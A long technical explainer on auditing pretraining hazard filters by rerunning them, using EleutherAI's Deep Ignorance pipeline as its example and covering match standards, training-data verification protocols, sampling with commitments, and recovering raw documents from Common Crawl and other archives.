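# Rerunning a pretraining hazard-filtering pipeline to reproduce its original output

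## What hazard filtering does to a corpus and what a rerun tests

A pretraining corpus is the text from which a language model first learns. It typically holds hundreds of millions of documents, most of them web pages. The model learns by predicting each token (a fragment of text) from the ones before it, and in doing so picks up facts, including some about dangerous subjects such as work with pathogens. Hazard filtering removes documents on such subjects before training starts.

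Developers can also add defences after pretraining, by training the model to refuse certain requests or by screening what users type. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 blog post on the non-profit research group's own filtering study, calls these measures fragile because they suppress knowledge that the model still has. They are weakest in open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and retrain the model until it stops refusing. A model that never learned the material can reveal much less of it, even if a user removes all of its refusals.

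EleutherAI also complained that some developers report filtering for safety, but none describes the method, the amount of text removed or the measured effect. Outsiders therefore have to take the developer's word for what was done. A rerun lets an auditor check some of what the developer says. The auditor runs the original input documents through the filter again with the recorded settings and checks whether the same documents come out.

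### The stages in order

The order of the stages matters, because each one works on whatever the previous one produced.

The developer first crawls the web or downloads an existing crawl, and often adds scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and question-and-answer sites. An extraction program then turns each web page into plain text by stripping out markup, menus and advertisements. Different extraction programs can produce different text from the same page, and all later stages work only on the extracted text.

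Deduplication comes next, because text is often repeated across the web. The pipeline keeps only one document from each group of exact copies or near-duplicates, which are documents whose texts overlap heavily. Whether a document is kept at this stage therefore depends on which other documents are present, whereas the two hazard filters assess each document by its own text.

The first of these filters is the blocklist, a list of terms. A program searches every document for the terms and keeps any document that contains fewer than a set number of them. Depending on the design, the pipeline either removes the rest or passes them to a classifier as escalated documents. The classifier is a small model trained on labelled examples to score each text between 0 and 1, and the pipeline removes documents that score above a set threshold. Looking up strings takes very little computation, while running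 a model over text needs GPUs, so the blocklist runs first and the classifier doesn't have to process most of the documents.

Finally, the pipeline writes the remaining documents to files, which make up the filtered corpus. The raw corpus is all the documents that entered the pipeline. At the end of each stage, a careful developer also saves a manifest, a list of document identifiers and content hashes (short fingerprints computed from the text).

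### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

EleutherAI, with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, published one such pipeline in unusual detail. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with three short texts. A sentence about Albert Camus contains no listed term, so the pipeline keeps it. Advice to cover a cough mentions pathogens, so it goes to the classifier, gets a low score and also stays. A text that starts to list the steps for making a pathogen goes to the classifier too, but it scores high and the pipeline removes it. The preprint (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) links to the filtering code, the models and the two data mixes, which makes the study a practical example for an auditor.

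The raw corpus for pretraining held 409,935,485 documents, or about 500 billion tokens. The team used a deduplicated version of DCLM, an English-language web corpus, that the company Zyphra had already prepared. The team used a second set of 50 billion tokens for annealing, a short final phase of training that restarts the learning rate and favours high-quality and specialised text. Half of these tokens came from DCLM pages not yet used in training, and the rest came from scientific papers, Wikipedia, StackExchange, instruction-following examples and a few science question sets. The paper reports 89,061,637 documents in this second set, but the rows of its table add up to 88,961,637, which is 100,000 fewer, so an auditor who needs the total as a denominator should count the files.

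The blocklist was built from 15,231 scientific papers in the training data of WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark of biology knowledge. Experts had labelled these papers as containing "proxy" knowledge, facts that are harmless in themselves but needed for biological-weapons work. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from each paper and, in a second pass, confirmed that each term was relevant to biorisk on its own. The final list has 6,178 terms. Proxy papers account for at least 40% of each term's occurrences in the labelled biology papers. The list still includes everyday laboratory vocabulary such as "bioinformatics" alongside the names of viruses.

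A document moves to the next filtering stage only if it contains about two of these terms (the paper gives two inconsistent versions of the cutoff). The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 34.5 million) and 9.36% of the annealing documents (about 8.3 million).

For the second stage, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a text classifier far smaller than the language models trained on the filtered data, on 198,184 labelled documents. Many documents exceed the classifier's 8,192-token limit, so the pipeline splits them into chunks, scores each chunk and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. They settled on this very low threshold as one that removed about 5% of the annealing set, and they say they preferred to remove too much. Long documents have more chunks and therefore more chances to be removed. If a chunk's score is near the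 threshold, a slight shift between runs can change whether the whole document is kept.

The study combined these stages in several ways, and the table below shows three of them. The document counts are the published totals multiplied by the published percentages.

| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Blocklist alone: 8.42% (34.5 million) | Blocklist alone: 9.36% (8.3 million) |
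| Weak | Blocklist alone: 8.42% (34.5 million) | Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105: 4.96% (4.4 million) |
| Extra weak | Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5: 0.94% (3.9 million) | Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5: 2.02% (1.8 million) |

As methods, the strong filter is the blocklist alone, and the weak filter is the blocklist followed by the classifier. But the model called "Weak Filter" in the main results used the classifier only on its annealing data. A separate released model used both stages throughout, at the 0.0105 threshold. An auditor who confused the two models would run the classifier over 34.5 million pretraining documents that the original pipeline had dropped, keep many of them, and report a large discrepancy caused only by the misread label.

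For the weak filter, the team also replaced the annealing documents it removed with others that the blocklist had escalated and the classifier had approved, so that the share of scientific text stayed roughly constant.

On WMDP-Bio questions asked without showing the answer options, the unfiltered model scored 36.3%, the weak-filter model 26.8% and the strong-filter model 24.4%, where guessing gives 25%. Their average scores on four general benchmarks were 56.1%, 57.9% and 55.5%, in the same order. After fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related papers, the filtered models still scored lower than the unfiltered one on biothreat questions, though they could readily use biothreat information when a prompt supplied it.

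### What the auditor compares

The original run is the developer's first execution of the pipeline, and its output is what the auditor checks. The rerun is the auditor's later execution, using whatever survives of the same raw documents and recorded settings. Each run produces a filtered corpus, and the auditor compares the two document by document.

The audit compares the developer's filtered corpus, D, with the auditor's, A. An extra document is in D but not in A, either because the rerun removed it or because the raw corpus does not contain it. A missing document is in A but not in D. The two runs match when there are no extra or missing documents.

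Extra documents, which appear in the original corpus but not in the rerun's output, are the greater safety concern because the model may have learned from text that the stated filter should have removed. Missing documents, which appear only in the rerun's output, are also evidence that something other than the recorded settings shaped the corpus, though they seem less serious because removing too much text harms nobody.

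Comparing totals is not enough, because two runs could both remove 8.42% of the pretraining set and disagree about thousands of individual documents. The weak filter's replacements also need to be compared individually. If the rerun draws different replacements, the outputs will differ even if both runs removed exactly the same documents.

### What a match supports

A match supports the claim that these settings produce this filtered corpus from these raw documents. That is narrower than "the developer filtered its data properly", but it does rule out several ways the developer's account could be false. For example, the developer could have skipped a stage, used an older blocklist, or put a batch of useful documents back in afterwards.

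The published thresholds illustrate how visible such a departure can be. Suppose a developer claimed to have filtered the annealing set at 0.0105 but actually used 0.5. The pipeline removes 4.96% of the documents at 0.0105 and 2.02% at 0.5. Ignoring replacements, the rerun would show that the developer's set contains about 2.6 million documents that the claimed threshold would have removed, far too many for noise to explain.

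The claim still depends on its inputs. If someone doctored the raw corpus before recording it, the rerun will reproduce the effects of those changes.

A match is also no evidence that the filter catches the right documents, because a perfect rerun repeats the original run's mistakes. On labelled test papers, the Deep Ignorance blocklist caught 98% of the proxy documents, but only 58% of what it flagged was proxy material, and that figure fell to 44% when the test set included ordinary web documents. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure accuracy on the actual pretraining and annealing data because labelling enough of it would have been too much work, but they think their filters clearly have high false-positive rates. Their random sample of documents removed by the weak filter includes a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, a news item about oil prices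 and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code.

A rerun also repeats the filter's misses. The team trained its classifier only on English text, so the filter might miss a hazardous document in another language, and a rerun would then miss it too. The best evidence that the filter caught enough comes from the trained models, whose scores on some biothreat questions fell to near chance, and an auditor cannot get that evidence by comparing the original output with the rerun's.

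### Whether the model learned from the filtered corpus

A match also doesn't show that the developer trained on the filtered corpus. The developer could filter a corpus correctly, submit it for audit, and then train on the unfiltered version or mix some of the removed documents back in before training.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this problem proof of training data. A Prover (the developer) claims that a certain dataset produced a certain set of model weights, and a Verifier (the auditor) must decide whether to believe the claim. A valid protocol must accept an honest claim with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and reject a false one with probability at least 1 − δ₂, even if the Prover cheats using any feasible amount of computing power. Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be well below one half.

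Filtering takes little enough computation to repeat, at under 1% of the training computation in the Deep Ignorance study. Repeating the training as well would take far more. Choi and colleagues note that a government that routinely repeated training runs would need as much computing power for its audits as all AI developers combined, and that hardware noise would still prevent the final weights from matching exactly.

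They propose instead that the developer hand over a training transcript containing the data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training). The Verifier can then retrain a few segments between neighbouring checkpoints and check whether the resulting weights are close to the reported ones, relative to how much the weights changed in that segment.

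A cheaper test uses the fact that models briefly overfit to what they have just read. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the authors define

memorisation(d, W) = average loss of W on held-out documents − loss of W on d

where loss is the model's prediction error. In experiments with GPT-2 and with the Pythia models, this quantity peaked on average at the checkpoint saved right after the model had trained on d. Checkpoints that a developer invented lack the peak. Testing 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the original cost of training. The protocol also derives the order of the training data from a hash of the whole dataset, so that changing one bit of one document produces a completely different order. This makes it very hard to find a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

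The method is good at detecting when a developer skipped data it claims to have used, but weaker at detecting undeclared additions, which matter most to a hazard auditor. The memorisation test misses them because the Verifier cannot test documents it does not know about. Retraining a segment where data was added exposes the addition, but a modest amount added in only a few segments can still go unnoticed. The filter rerun does list the documents a cheating developer would want to put back, so the auditor could run the memorisation test on those. The paper did not test this check, which is inferred from its method, and a developer could probably defeat it by rewording the text.

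Later work has gone in two directions. One uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. This would help with a drawback of the 2023 protocol, which requires the developer to disclose its data, weights and code. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later query the committed data and weights. *ZKPROV* (2025) adds a check that the dataset came from an approved source. In principle, an auditor whose rerun succeeded could give that approval.

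Liu and Sharma (2026) judge in *Training Witnesses* that these proofs are usually too slow to be practical. They cite a system that needs just under a second per training step for a model of 10 million parameters. The Deep Ignorance models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained for 131,130 steps. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, which is a crude assumption, the proof would take nearly three years for a training run that lasted about five days.

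Liu and Sharma instead have the developer's own system record evidence during training. At every step, it logs a hash of the data batch and a compact projection of the weights in a signed chain of records, and it replays a random sample of steps to check them. In tests on models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters, replaying 1% of the steps caught both undeclared additions and omissions with near certainty, at the doses that poisoning research has found effective. Training the 2-billion-parameter model took at most 19% longer. They also report that their system detects added data far more reliably than the 2023 method.

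This is the most promising of the three approaches for hazard filtering because it directly addresses undeclared additions. However, the developer must switch it on before training begins, so it cannot help auditors with models that already exist. The fast version also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with an obfuscated program running on the developer's own machines, which is a strong assumption if the developer has a motive to cheat.

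The certificate covers training but not filtering. It can link a model to the batches it was trained on, and rerunning the filtering pipeline links the filtered corpus to its raw documents. To connect the two, the developer has to hash the filtered files when the pipeline writes them and show that training read those same files.

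## Choosing which stages to rerun and what counts as the same output

Before running anything, the auditor has to decide how much of the pipeline to repeat and what will count as a match. The auditor should write both decisions down then, because someone who picks the standard after seeing the differences can usually find one that the developer passes.

### Four standards of sameness

The strictest standard is identical bytes. The auditor hashes every file in the two filtered corpora, and if the hashes agree, the outputs are the same in every respect, including the order of the documents. But this test also fails reruns for reasons unrelated to filtering, such as a newer compression library or parallel processes that finish in a different order. A mismatch also doesn't show how much the outputs differ, since the hash changes whether the difference is one timestamp or a million restored documents.

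Software developers have long used this standard. The Reproducible Builds project helps people check that a program came from its published source code. Its *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate "bit-by-bit identical copies of all specified artifacts". The distributor specifies the artifacts, usually excluding by-products such as build logs. According to notes from a project working session, the check should also need "no specialized comparator". If some output varies for no good reason, the developer has to remove it during the build so that a checksum is enough to compare the results.

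Large projects can enforce this rule. According to *bits from the release team* (2026), the Linux distribution Debian now blocks new packages that fail to reproduce, although Gevers (2026) added in *Re: bits from the release team* that the team expects some exceptions.

The rule works less well when the build environments differ. Dietrich, White and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of Binary Equivalence for the Comparison of Binaries from Alternative Builds*, compared 14,156 pairs of Java packages that different providers had built from equivalent source code. In 3,750 pairs (26.49%), at least one compiled file differed. Compilers can turn the same code into different bytes without any tampering, and under looser tests of equivalence the share of differing pairs fell to 13.65% in some cases. Google's OSS Rebuild tool also uses a looser test, removing known sources of instability from both packages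 before comparing them, according to Google's *Open Source Security*. But a loose test can pass pairs it should fail, which *DALEQ* (2025), a follow-up to the Java study, calls spurious equivalences. Wheeler, in *Introducing: Semantically reproducible builds*, reports that the developers of another tool now call their looser standard "semantically equivalent" instead of reproducible to avoid confusion. An auditor should likewise state which standard a corpus met.

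Two different program files can be equivalent if they behave the same way when run, but a corpus has no behaviour to compare, so the auditor has to decide which differences are harmless. Differences in compression and file order are easy to exclude, because both parties can sort their manifests by content hash, hash the sorted list, and check that the two hashes match.

This gives the next standard, the same set of documents. It doesn't detect changes in order, or repetition unless the manifest also records how many copies of each document the corpus contains. Without those counts, a developer could include a hazardous paper fifty times where the rerun has it once, and the sets would still match. Changing even one character in a document produces two mismatches, one extra document and one missing.

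Under a looser standard, the two runs only have to make the same decision on each document. The auditor matches documents by identifier and checks that both runs either kept or removed each one. This works even when the outputs can't be identical, for instance because some raw documents have disappeared or the weak filter drew different replacements. However, it misses documents that never went through the filter, which have no decision to compare, and any edits to the text after filtering. The auditor therefore has to check separately that every document in the developer's filtered corpus also appears in the raw corpus with the same content hash.

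Matching the classifier's scores to within a small tolerance doesn't guarantee the same filtering decisions, because two scores within the tolerance can fall on opposite sides of the hazard filter's threshold. A tolerance is fine for a search engine, and *Lit2Vec* (Amiri, Mohammad Jafari and colleagues, 2026) used one for a corpus of 582,683 chemistry papers. It regenerated the corpus's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each paragraph's meaning, and accepted them as reproducible with a cosine similarity of at least 0.999999, where 1 means that two embeddings point in exactly the same direction.

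The loosest standard is the same removal rate. Two runs can meet it while removing different documents, and because published rates are rounded, they may not even have removed the same number. A published rate of 8.42% could be anything between 8.415% and 8.425%, a range of about 41,000 documents in the Deep Ignorance pretraining set. Comparing rates is useful as a quick check for a badly wrong threshold, or when the developer kept nothing else to compare.

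The sensible standard for a hazard-filter audit is that the rerun makes the same decision on each document at the two filter stages and produces a final corpus with the same documents and the same number of copies of each.

### Chained and stage-by-stage reruns

Each stage in a chained rerun takes the rerun's own output from the previous stage as input, whereas a stage-by-stage rerun uses the output the developer saved from that previous stage.

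Suppose the raw corpus has five documents. A′ is a near-duplicate of A but has an extra paragraph full of virology terms. B contains no listed terms, while C and D each contain several. The classifier scores C low and D high. The developer's deduplication kept A, while the auditor's keeps A′, perhaps because the files arrived in a different order.

| | Developer's original run | Chained rerun | Stage-by-stage rerun |
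|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication keeps | A, B, C, D | A′, B, C, D | A′, B, C, D |
| Blocklist escalates | C, D | A′, C, D | C, D |
| Classifier removes | D | A′, D | D |
| Documents left | A, B, C | B, C | A, B, C |

In the chained rerun, the one early difference affects every later stage. Both filters worked as described, but Document A ends up as an extra document, as though the developer had kept something the filter should have removed. In the stage-by-stage rerun, the difference shows up only in deduplication, where it arose.

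The stage-by-stage method relies on files from the developer, who could add documents between two stages. Each stage's output would still match, because the auditor would be rerunning the stage on the altered input. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) therefore requires proof both that each process ran honestly and that its inputs were the previous process's outputs. Liu and Sharma build the same link into their training records. Each record contains hashes of the model's state before and after a step, and the hash after one step has to equal the hash before the next. For a filtering pipeline, the auditor checks that the manifest of documents leaving one stage matches the manifest of documents entering the next.

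An auditor who has done the stage-by-stage rerun can get the chained result with very little extra work. The two hazard filters assess each document by its own text, so the auditor only needs to run them on the documents that differ after deduplication (A′ in the example). This shortcut assumes the classifier is batch invariant, meaning a document's score does not depend on which other documents the GPU processes with it.

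If the developer saved no intermediate outputs, only the chained rerun is possible. Document counts from after each stage still help, because they show roughly where a large discrepancy began. Amiri and colleagues publish these counts for their ten steps, starting from 200 million records.

The auditor also has to decide which stage to start from. To audit the Deep Ignorance filtering, the auditor can start with Zyphra's deduplicated release and check by hash that the team used the same files. Repeating the deduplication would test Zyphra's work rather than the filtering.

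### The cost of a full rerun

O'Brien and colleagues report that their end-to-end filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or about 2,880 GPU-hours. That is around 18% of the roughly 15,632 GPU-hours it took to train one model.

The classifier did far less arithmetic than the published figure of 2,880 GPU-hours suggests. It used 6.92 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations (FLOPs) on the pretraining set and 7.77 × 10¹⁸ on the annealing set. The total, about 7.7 × 10¹⁹, is roughly 0.25% of the 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs used in training, and would have taken about 38 GPU-hours at the speed the GPUs reached during training. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but likely reasons include time spent reading files, waiting for the CPU stage and running a small model on half-empty batches. A well-organised rerun could take far fewer GPU-hours, but an auditor should plan for 2,880.

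The compute required also depends on which model is being audited. Rerunning the strong filter requires no GPUs, and auditing the "Weak Filter" model requires only the annealing portion of the classifier work, about a tenth of the total.

The paper's own estimate for the whole filter is higher, at 0.83% of training compute, because it includes building the filter. Most of that compute went to running Llama 3.3 70B, largely to generate synthetic data. The auditor can skip the building stage and use the archived blocklist and classifier weights. Both count as recorded settings, and rebuilding them would spoil the comparison. A language model prompted again for technical terms would probably return a slightly different list, and a retrained classifier would give slightly different scores. Many documents would then get a different filtering result for reasons unrelated to the original run.

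That doesn't test how the filter was made. A developer who wanted to keep certain papers could delete their terms from the blocklist beforehand, or train the classifier to give those papers low scores, and the rerun would still match exactly. Some easy checks help with the blocklist. The auditor can read the terms, recompute the share of each term's occurrences that comes from proxy papers, and check the published catch rate on the labelled test papers. The classifier is harder to check. Scoring fresh labelled documents would reveal a general weakness, but probably not a narrow blind spot that someone had planted.

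### How many documents to sample

Sampling can reduce the GPU cost further. Suppose a fraction p of documents are mismatches and the auditor checks n documents at random. Each one matches with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n match is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants to rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

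Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Zero mismatches in 1,000 random documents therefore put the mismatch rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The same formula, rearranged as n ≈ 3/p, gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. If the two runs disagree about 240 documents in the annealing set, the sample size depends on how far the auditor can narrow down where those 240 documents are.

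| Where the 240 documents could be | Documents in that group | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the annealing set | 89,061,637 | About 1.1 million |
| Among the escalated documents | 8.34 million | About 104,000 |
| Among escalated documents that the classifier kept | 3.92 million | About 49,000 |

Sampling the whole set is wasteful because more than 90% of its documents never reach the classifier. The smallest sample is enough if the auditor is looking only for extra documents, which are more worrying. At the original run's pace, scoring 104,000 documents would take about seven GPU-hours.

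These savings depend on having the right list of escalated documents. If the developer's blocklist stage failed to flag a hazardous paper, that paper would not be on the developer's list, and the auditor could not find it by sampling from the list. The auditor should therefore run the blocklist over every document and use the result to draw up the list. This needs only CPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues describe the work as trivial to split between machines. The auditor should also compare the manifests in full, since that only means matching hashes. Only the classifier needs sampling, and the auditor has to score every chunk of each sampled document. Deduplication can't be sampled, because whether it keeps a document depends on the rest of the corpus.

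An auditor who can run the classifier on the full corpus should do so. A sample with no mismatches limits how many there could be in the corpus, but it doesn't identify them, and 240 mismatched documents could include papers that the filter was meant to remove. The sample may also contain mismatches because GPU scores vary slightly between runs. A single mismatch raises the upper limit on the mismatch rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and in that case the auditor needs a tolerance set in advance.

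### Committing before sampling

The sampling arithmetic is valid only if the developer doesn't know which documents the auditor will check. A sample of 104,000 is only about 1.25% of the escalated annealing documents. A developer who knew the sample in advance could filter those documents properly, correct their entries in the manifest and leave the rest as they were.

The developer therefore has to commit to its manifests before anyone draws the sample. A cryptographic commitment is a short value that the developer publishes and later "opens" by revealing the data behind it. According to Balan and colleagues, the value must reveal nothing about the data before then, and the developer must not be able to open it with different data.

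A common way to commit to a long list is a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry was in the list, the developer reveals it along with the neighbouring hashes on its path to the root, about 27 of them for a list of 89 million entries. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses a Merkle tree to commit to a list of document identifiers, and an auditor recomputes the root. Identifiers alone are not enough for a hazard filter, because the developer could change the text behind one. Each entry should also include the content hash and the decision, plus a secret random value to stop outsiders from guessing which web pages are in the corpus. The developer should commit to the blocklist, the classifier weights and the threshold at the same time. Choi and colleagues have the developer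 commit to its training seed in advance, and the same precaution would suit the random draw of the weak filter's replacement documents.

The choice of sample also needs protection from manipulation. If a formula picked the sample from the Merkle root alone, the developer could keep making trivial changes to the manifest until the sample contained no bad documents. With a sample sized for 95% detection, that would take about 20 attempts on average. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking AI training, prevents this by combining the committed roots with public randomness that becomes available only after the provider has posted them. This stops the developer from predicting the sample and the auditor from influencing it.

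Committing to a log doesn't guarantee that its entries are true. In Proof-of-Learning, an earlier scheme for checking training, the trainer keeps a log and a verifier reruns some of the logged steps. *SciCheck* (2026) cites later work showing that a dishonest trainer can produce a log that passes this check with less computation than honest training requires. A filtering log is harder to fake, at least at the blocklist stage, because the auditor repeats every decision there.

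The best time to commit is as each stage of the original run finishes. If the developer waits until the audit begins, the commitment cannot rule out that the developer rebuilt the corpus after training the model.

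## Recovering the raw documents

A commitment fixes what the developer says went into the pipeline, but the auditor still needs the documents themselves. To reproduce a web corpus, the auditor has to use a copy saved when the pages were originally crawled instead of downloading them again, because many of their addresses now return an error or different text.

### What the live web still returns

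Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) sampled web pages from each year from 2013 to 2023 and found that 38% of the 2013 pages were gone by 2023. The study's figure for pages from 2023 was about 8%, according to TechSpot's *Nothing lasts forever, not even internet web pages*. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) puts the yearly turnover of addresses on German university websites at about 27%. At that rate, 39% of the addresses would remain after three years.

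Many addresses that still work are also useless to an auditor. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) reports an October 2026 attempt to fetch 4,795 pages that a question-answering dataset had cited in 2023. By status code, 11.8% were dead and another 25.7% refused the automated client. Only 52.1% returned code 200, which signals success. By Zhang's automatic labels, nearly a quarter of those responses contained a bot check, an empty page frame or an error message instead of the page's main content. That leaves usable text for about 40% of the pages, roughly three years after they were cited.

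The figure would vary with the client and its location, and Zhang used only one location. In the wider study, a full browser got a 200 response from 43.5% of the blocked pages, though some responses lacked the content. It took about twelve times as long per page. However, *MegaWika 2* (2025), a collection of Wikipedia articles and their cited sources, estimates that a more robust scraper would improve its extraction rate by at most 15%.

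Pages that still load may have changed. Zhang found that 5.8% of live pages no longer supported the claims they had supported in 2023. This check can miss large changes, because a page can change a great deal and still support one claim. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) cites a study in which more than 75% of references pointed to content that had changed in some way since the citation.

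A bad download can also hide a real filtering failure. Suppose the developer wrongly kept a page of pathogen instructions, and its address now returns a bot check. The bot check contains no blocklist terms, so the rerun keeps it, and an auditor who matches documents by address sees that both runs kept the document. The auditor should accept a downloaded page only if its content hash matches the one in the manifest of the raw corpus. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) also compares content hashes to detect changes in web pages between daily samples.

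The same rule applies to the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public store of old web pages. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) looked up the 5.4 million addresses in Pew's sample. About 26% were dead, but the Wayback Machine had copies of most of these, so only about one address in ten was both dead and unarchived. A copy from a different month can still contain different text. Future coverage may also be thinner because a growing number of American news sites restrict the Internet Archive's crawler, according to Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026).

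### Fetching one page from Common Crawl

For most web corpora, the saved copy is Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of the web. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente et al., 2025) lists DCLM, the source of the Deep Ignorance pretraining data, as drawn entirely from Common Crawl.

Common Crawl publishes each crawl separately and stores the pages in WARC files, a standard archive format. According to Common Crawl, the April 2026 crawl holds 2.19 billion pages in 100,000 of these files, or about 22,000 pages per file. An index lists the captures. Each entry gives the page's address, the capture time, the name of the WARC file, the record's offset (the position of its first byte) and length, and a digest, which is a hash of the page as the crawler received it.

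An auditor can fetch a single page in four steps:

1. Find the page's address in the index for the right crawl. If the index lists several captures, choose the one with the recorded time.
2. Add Common Crawl's download prefix to the file name, and request only the bytes from *offset* to *offset + length − 1*.
3. Decompress those bytes. Common Crawl compresses each record separately, so the rest of the file isn't needed.
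4. Strip off the headers, compute the SHA-1 hash of the remaining page, and compare it with the digest.

Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026), in *MoganBert-TR*, used this kind of partial download to add recent Turkish pages to a training corpus. Their pipeline, which also extracted and filtered the text, processed about 430 to 590 records per second. At that speed, 410 million pages, the size of the Deep Ignorance pretraining set, would take 8 to 11 days. The auditor of that study can avoid most of this work by starting from Zyphra's release, and can then check a random sample of it against the original captures in Common Crawl.

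The digest covers the page with its markup, while the manifest's content hash covers only the extracted text. To check a page against the content hash, the auditor has to extract its text with the same program and settings as the original run. New manifests should use SHA-256, because researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

Common Crawl's crawler cut pages off at 1 MiB until March 2025 and has cut them off at 5 MiB since then, according to an erratum published with Skrenta's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a post by Common Crawl's executive director. For longer pages, the shortened version is the raw document, so downloading the full page would give the classifier chunks that the original run never scored.

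### Publishers' removal requests

Publishers have repeatedly asked Common Crawl to delete their articles. So far, these requests appear to have changed the index more than the archive. Skrenta says the foundation can't edit WARC files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools.

Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'* quotes a November 2025 investigation by *The Atlantic*, which found that a search for the New York Times website returned "no captures" for any crawl from 2013 through 2022, although most of those crawls contain the newspaper's articles. The investigation also found that none of the content files appeared to have changed since 2016, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies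 despite publisher objections*.

An empty search result is therefore weak evidence that a page is gone. An auditor who has the file name, offset and length can request the bytes without using the index, so developers should record all three for every document. A lawyer would need to determine whether the auditor may lawfully use an article that its publisher has asked Common Crawl to remove.

Publishers are now pressing for actual deletion. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that the trade body Digital Content Next sent a cease-and-desist letter in June 2026, demanding that Common Crawl remove its members' content from existing datasets. In the letter, the trade body also accuses Common Crawl of agreeing to some removals and later citing technical cost. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter. The News/Media Alliance, another trade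 body, made a similar demand in *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*.

If Common Crawl agreed to a removal request and cut a record out of a WARC file, every later record in that file would move, and thousands of saved offsets would point to the wrong bytes. Developers shouldn't rely on the archive staying as it is. Common Crawl publishes the legal opt-out requests it receives, and Tobitt notes that one entry covers more than 900 news websites. A developer could compare that list with the raw corpus to see which documents are most at risk, and save those first where the law allows.

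### Datasets that changed after training

Some training data came from packaged datasets, which their publishers can also withdraw or change. The best known case is Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books copied without permission. It was part of the Pile, which EleutherAI released in 2020, and of RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the data used to train Meta's first LLaMA model. The hosts of Books3 took it down in 2023 after a Danish anti-piracy group complained. When Deas and colleagues studied the Pile and RedPajama, only the portions without copyrighted text were available.

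An auditor of GPT-J, a model trained on the original Pile, could still recover those portions but has no legitimate public source for the books. Buying new copies wouldn't help, because a different edition or file format yields slightly different text, so the hashes wouldn't match. The auditor can see the original text only if the developer kept a private copy and may lawfully show it to them.

The removal of Books3 also shows how a dataset can change while keeping its name. People use "the Pile" for both the original corpus and the versions without the books, so a script that requests the dataset by name may run without error but return fewer documents than it did in 2021. If the auditor doesn't notice, every book in the developer's filtered corpus will look like a document the developer secretly added. Hashing the files before the rerun exposes the substitution. If the host keeps old versions,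 the auditor can also request a specific one by its revision identifier.

LAION, a German non-profit, replaced a dataset more openly. Its LAION-5B dataset contained 5.85 billion image links with captions. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some links led to suspected child sexual abuse material, and LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, renamed Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations.

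Most of the links and captions are therefore available again. The images are harder to recover because LAION never stored them. The auditor has to download them from the live web, and some will be missing. Nobody should try to recover the abuse images, which are illegal to possess in most countries. A hazard filter should have caught those images, so an ordinary rerun can't test the filter on the material that mattered most.

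Reddit and Stack Exchange have mainly changed who may download their data. In 2023 Reddit cut off Pushshift, an archive researchers used for bulk downloads of posts, and began charging for heavy use of its data interface. Collecting the posts again by scraping carries legal risk. Koenig (2026), in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*, reports that in December 2026 a federal judge let most of Reddit's case against the scraping company Oxylabs go ahead. Even authorised access returns posts as they stand today, after years of edits and deletions. An old Pushshift file is a better source if the auditor can lawfully obtain one and its hash matches.

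Stack Exchange still regularly publishes copies of its questions and answers. In 2024 it moved new copies from the Internet Archive to its own site, where users must log in and agree not to use them to train large language models. A filter audit doesn't train one, so this condition shouldn't be an obstacle. The Deep Ignorance annealing set includes StackExchange text, and users keep editing old answers, so the auditor needs the same edition that the set used.

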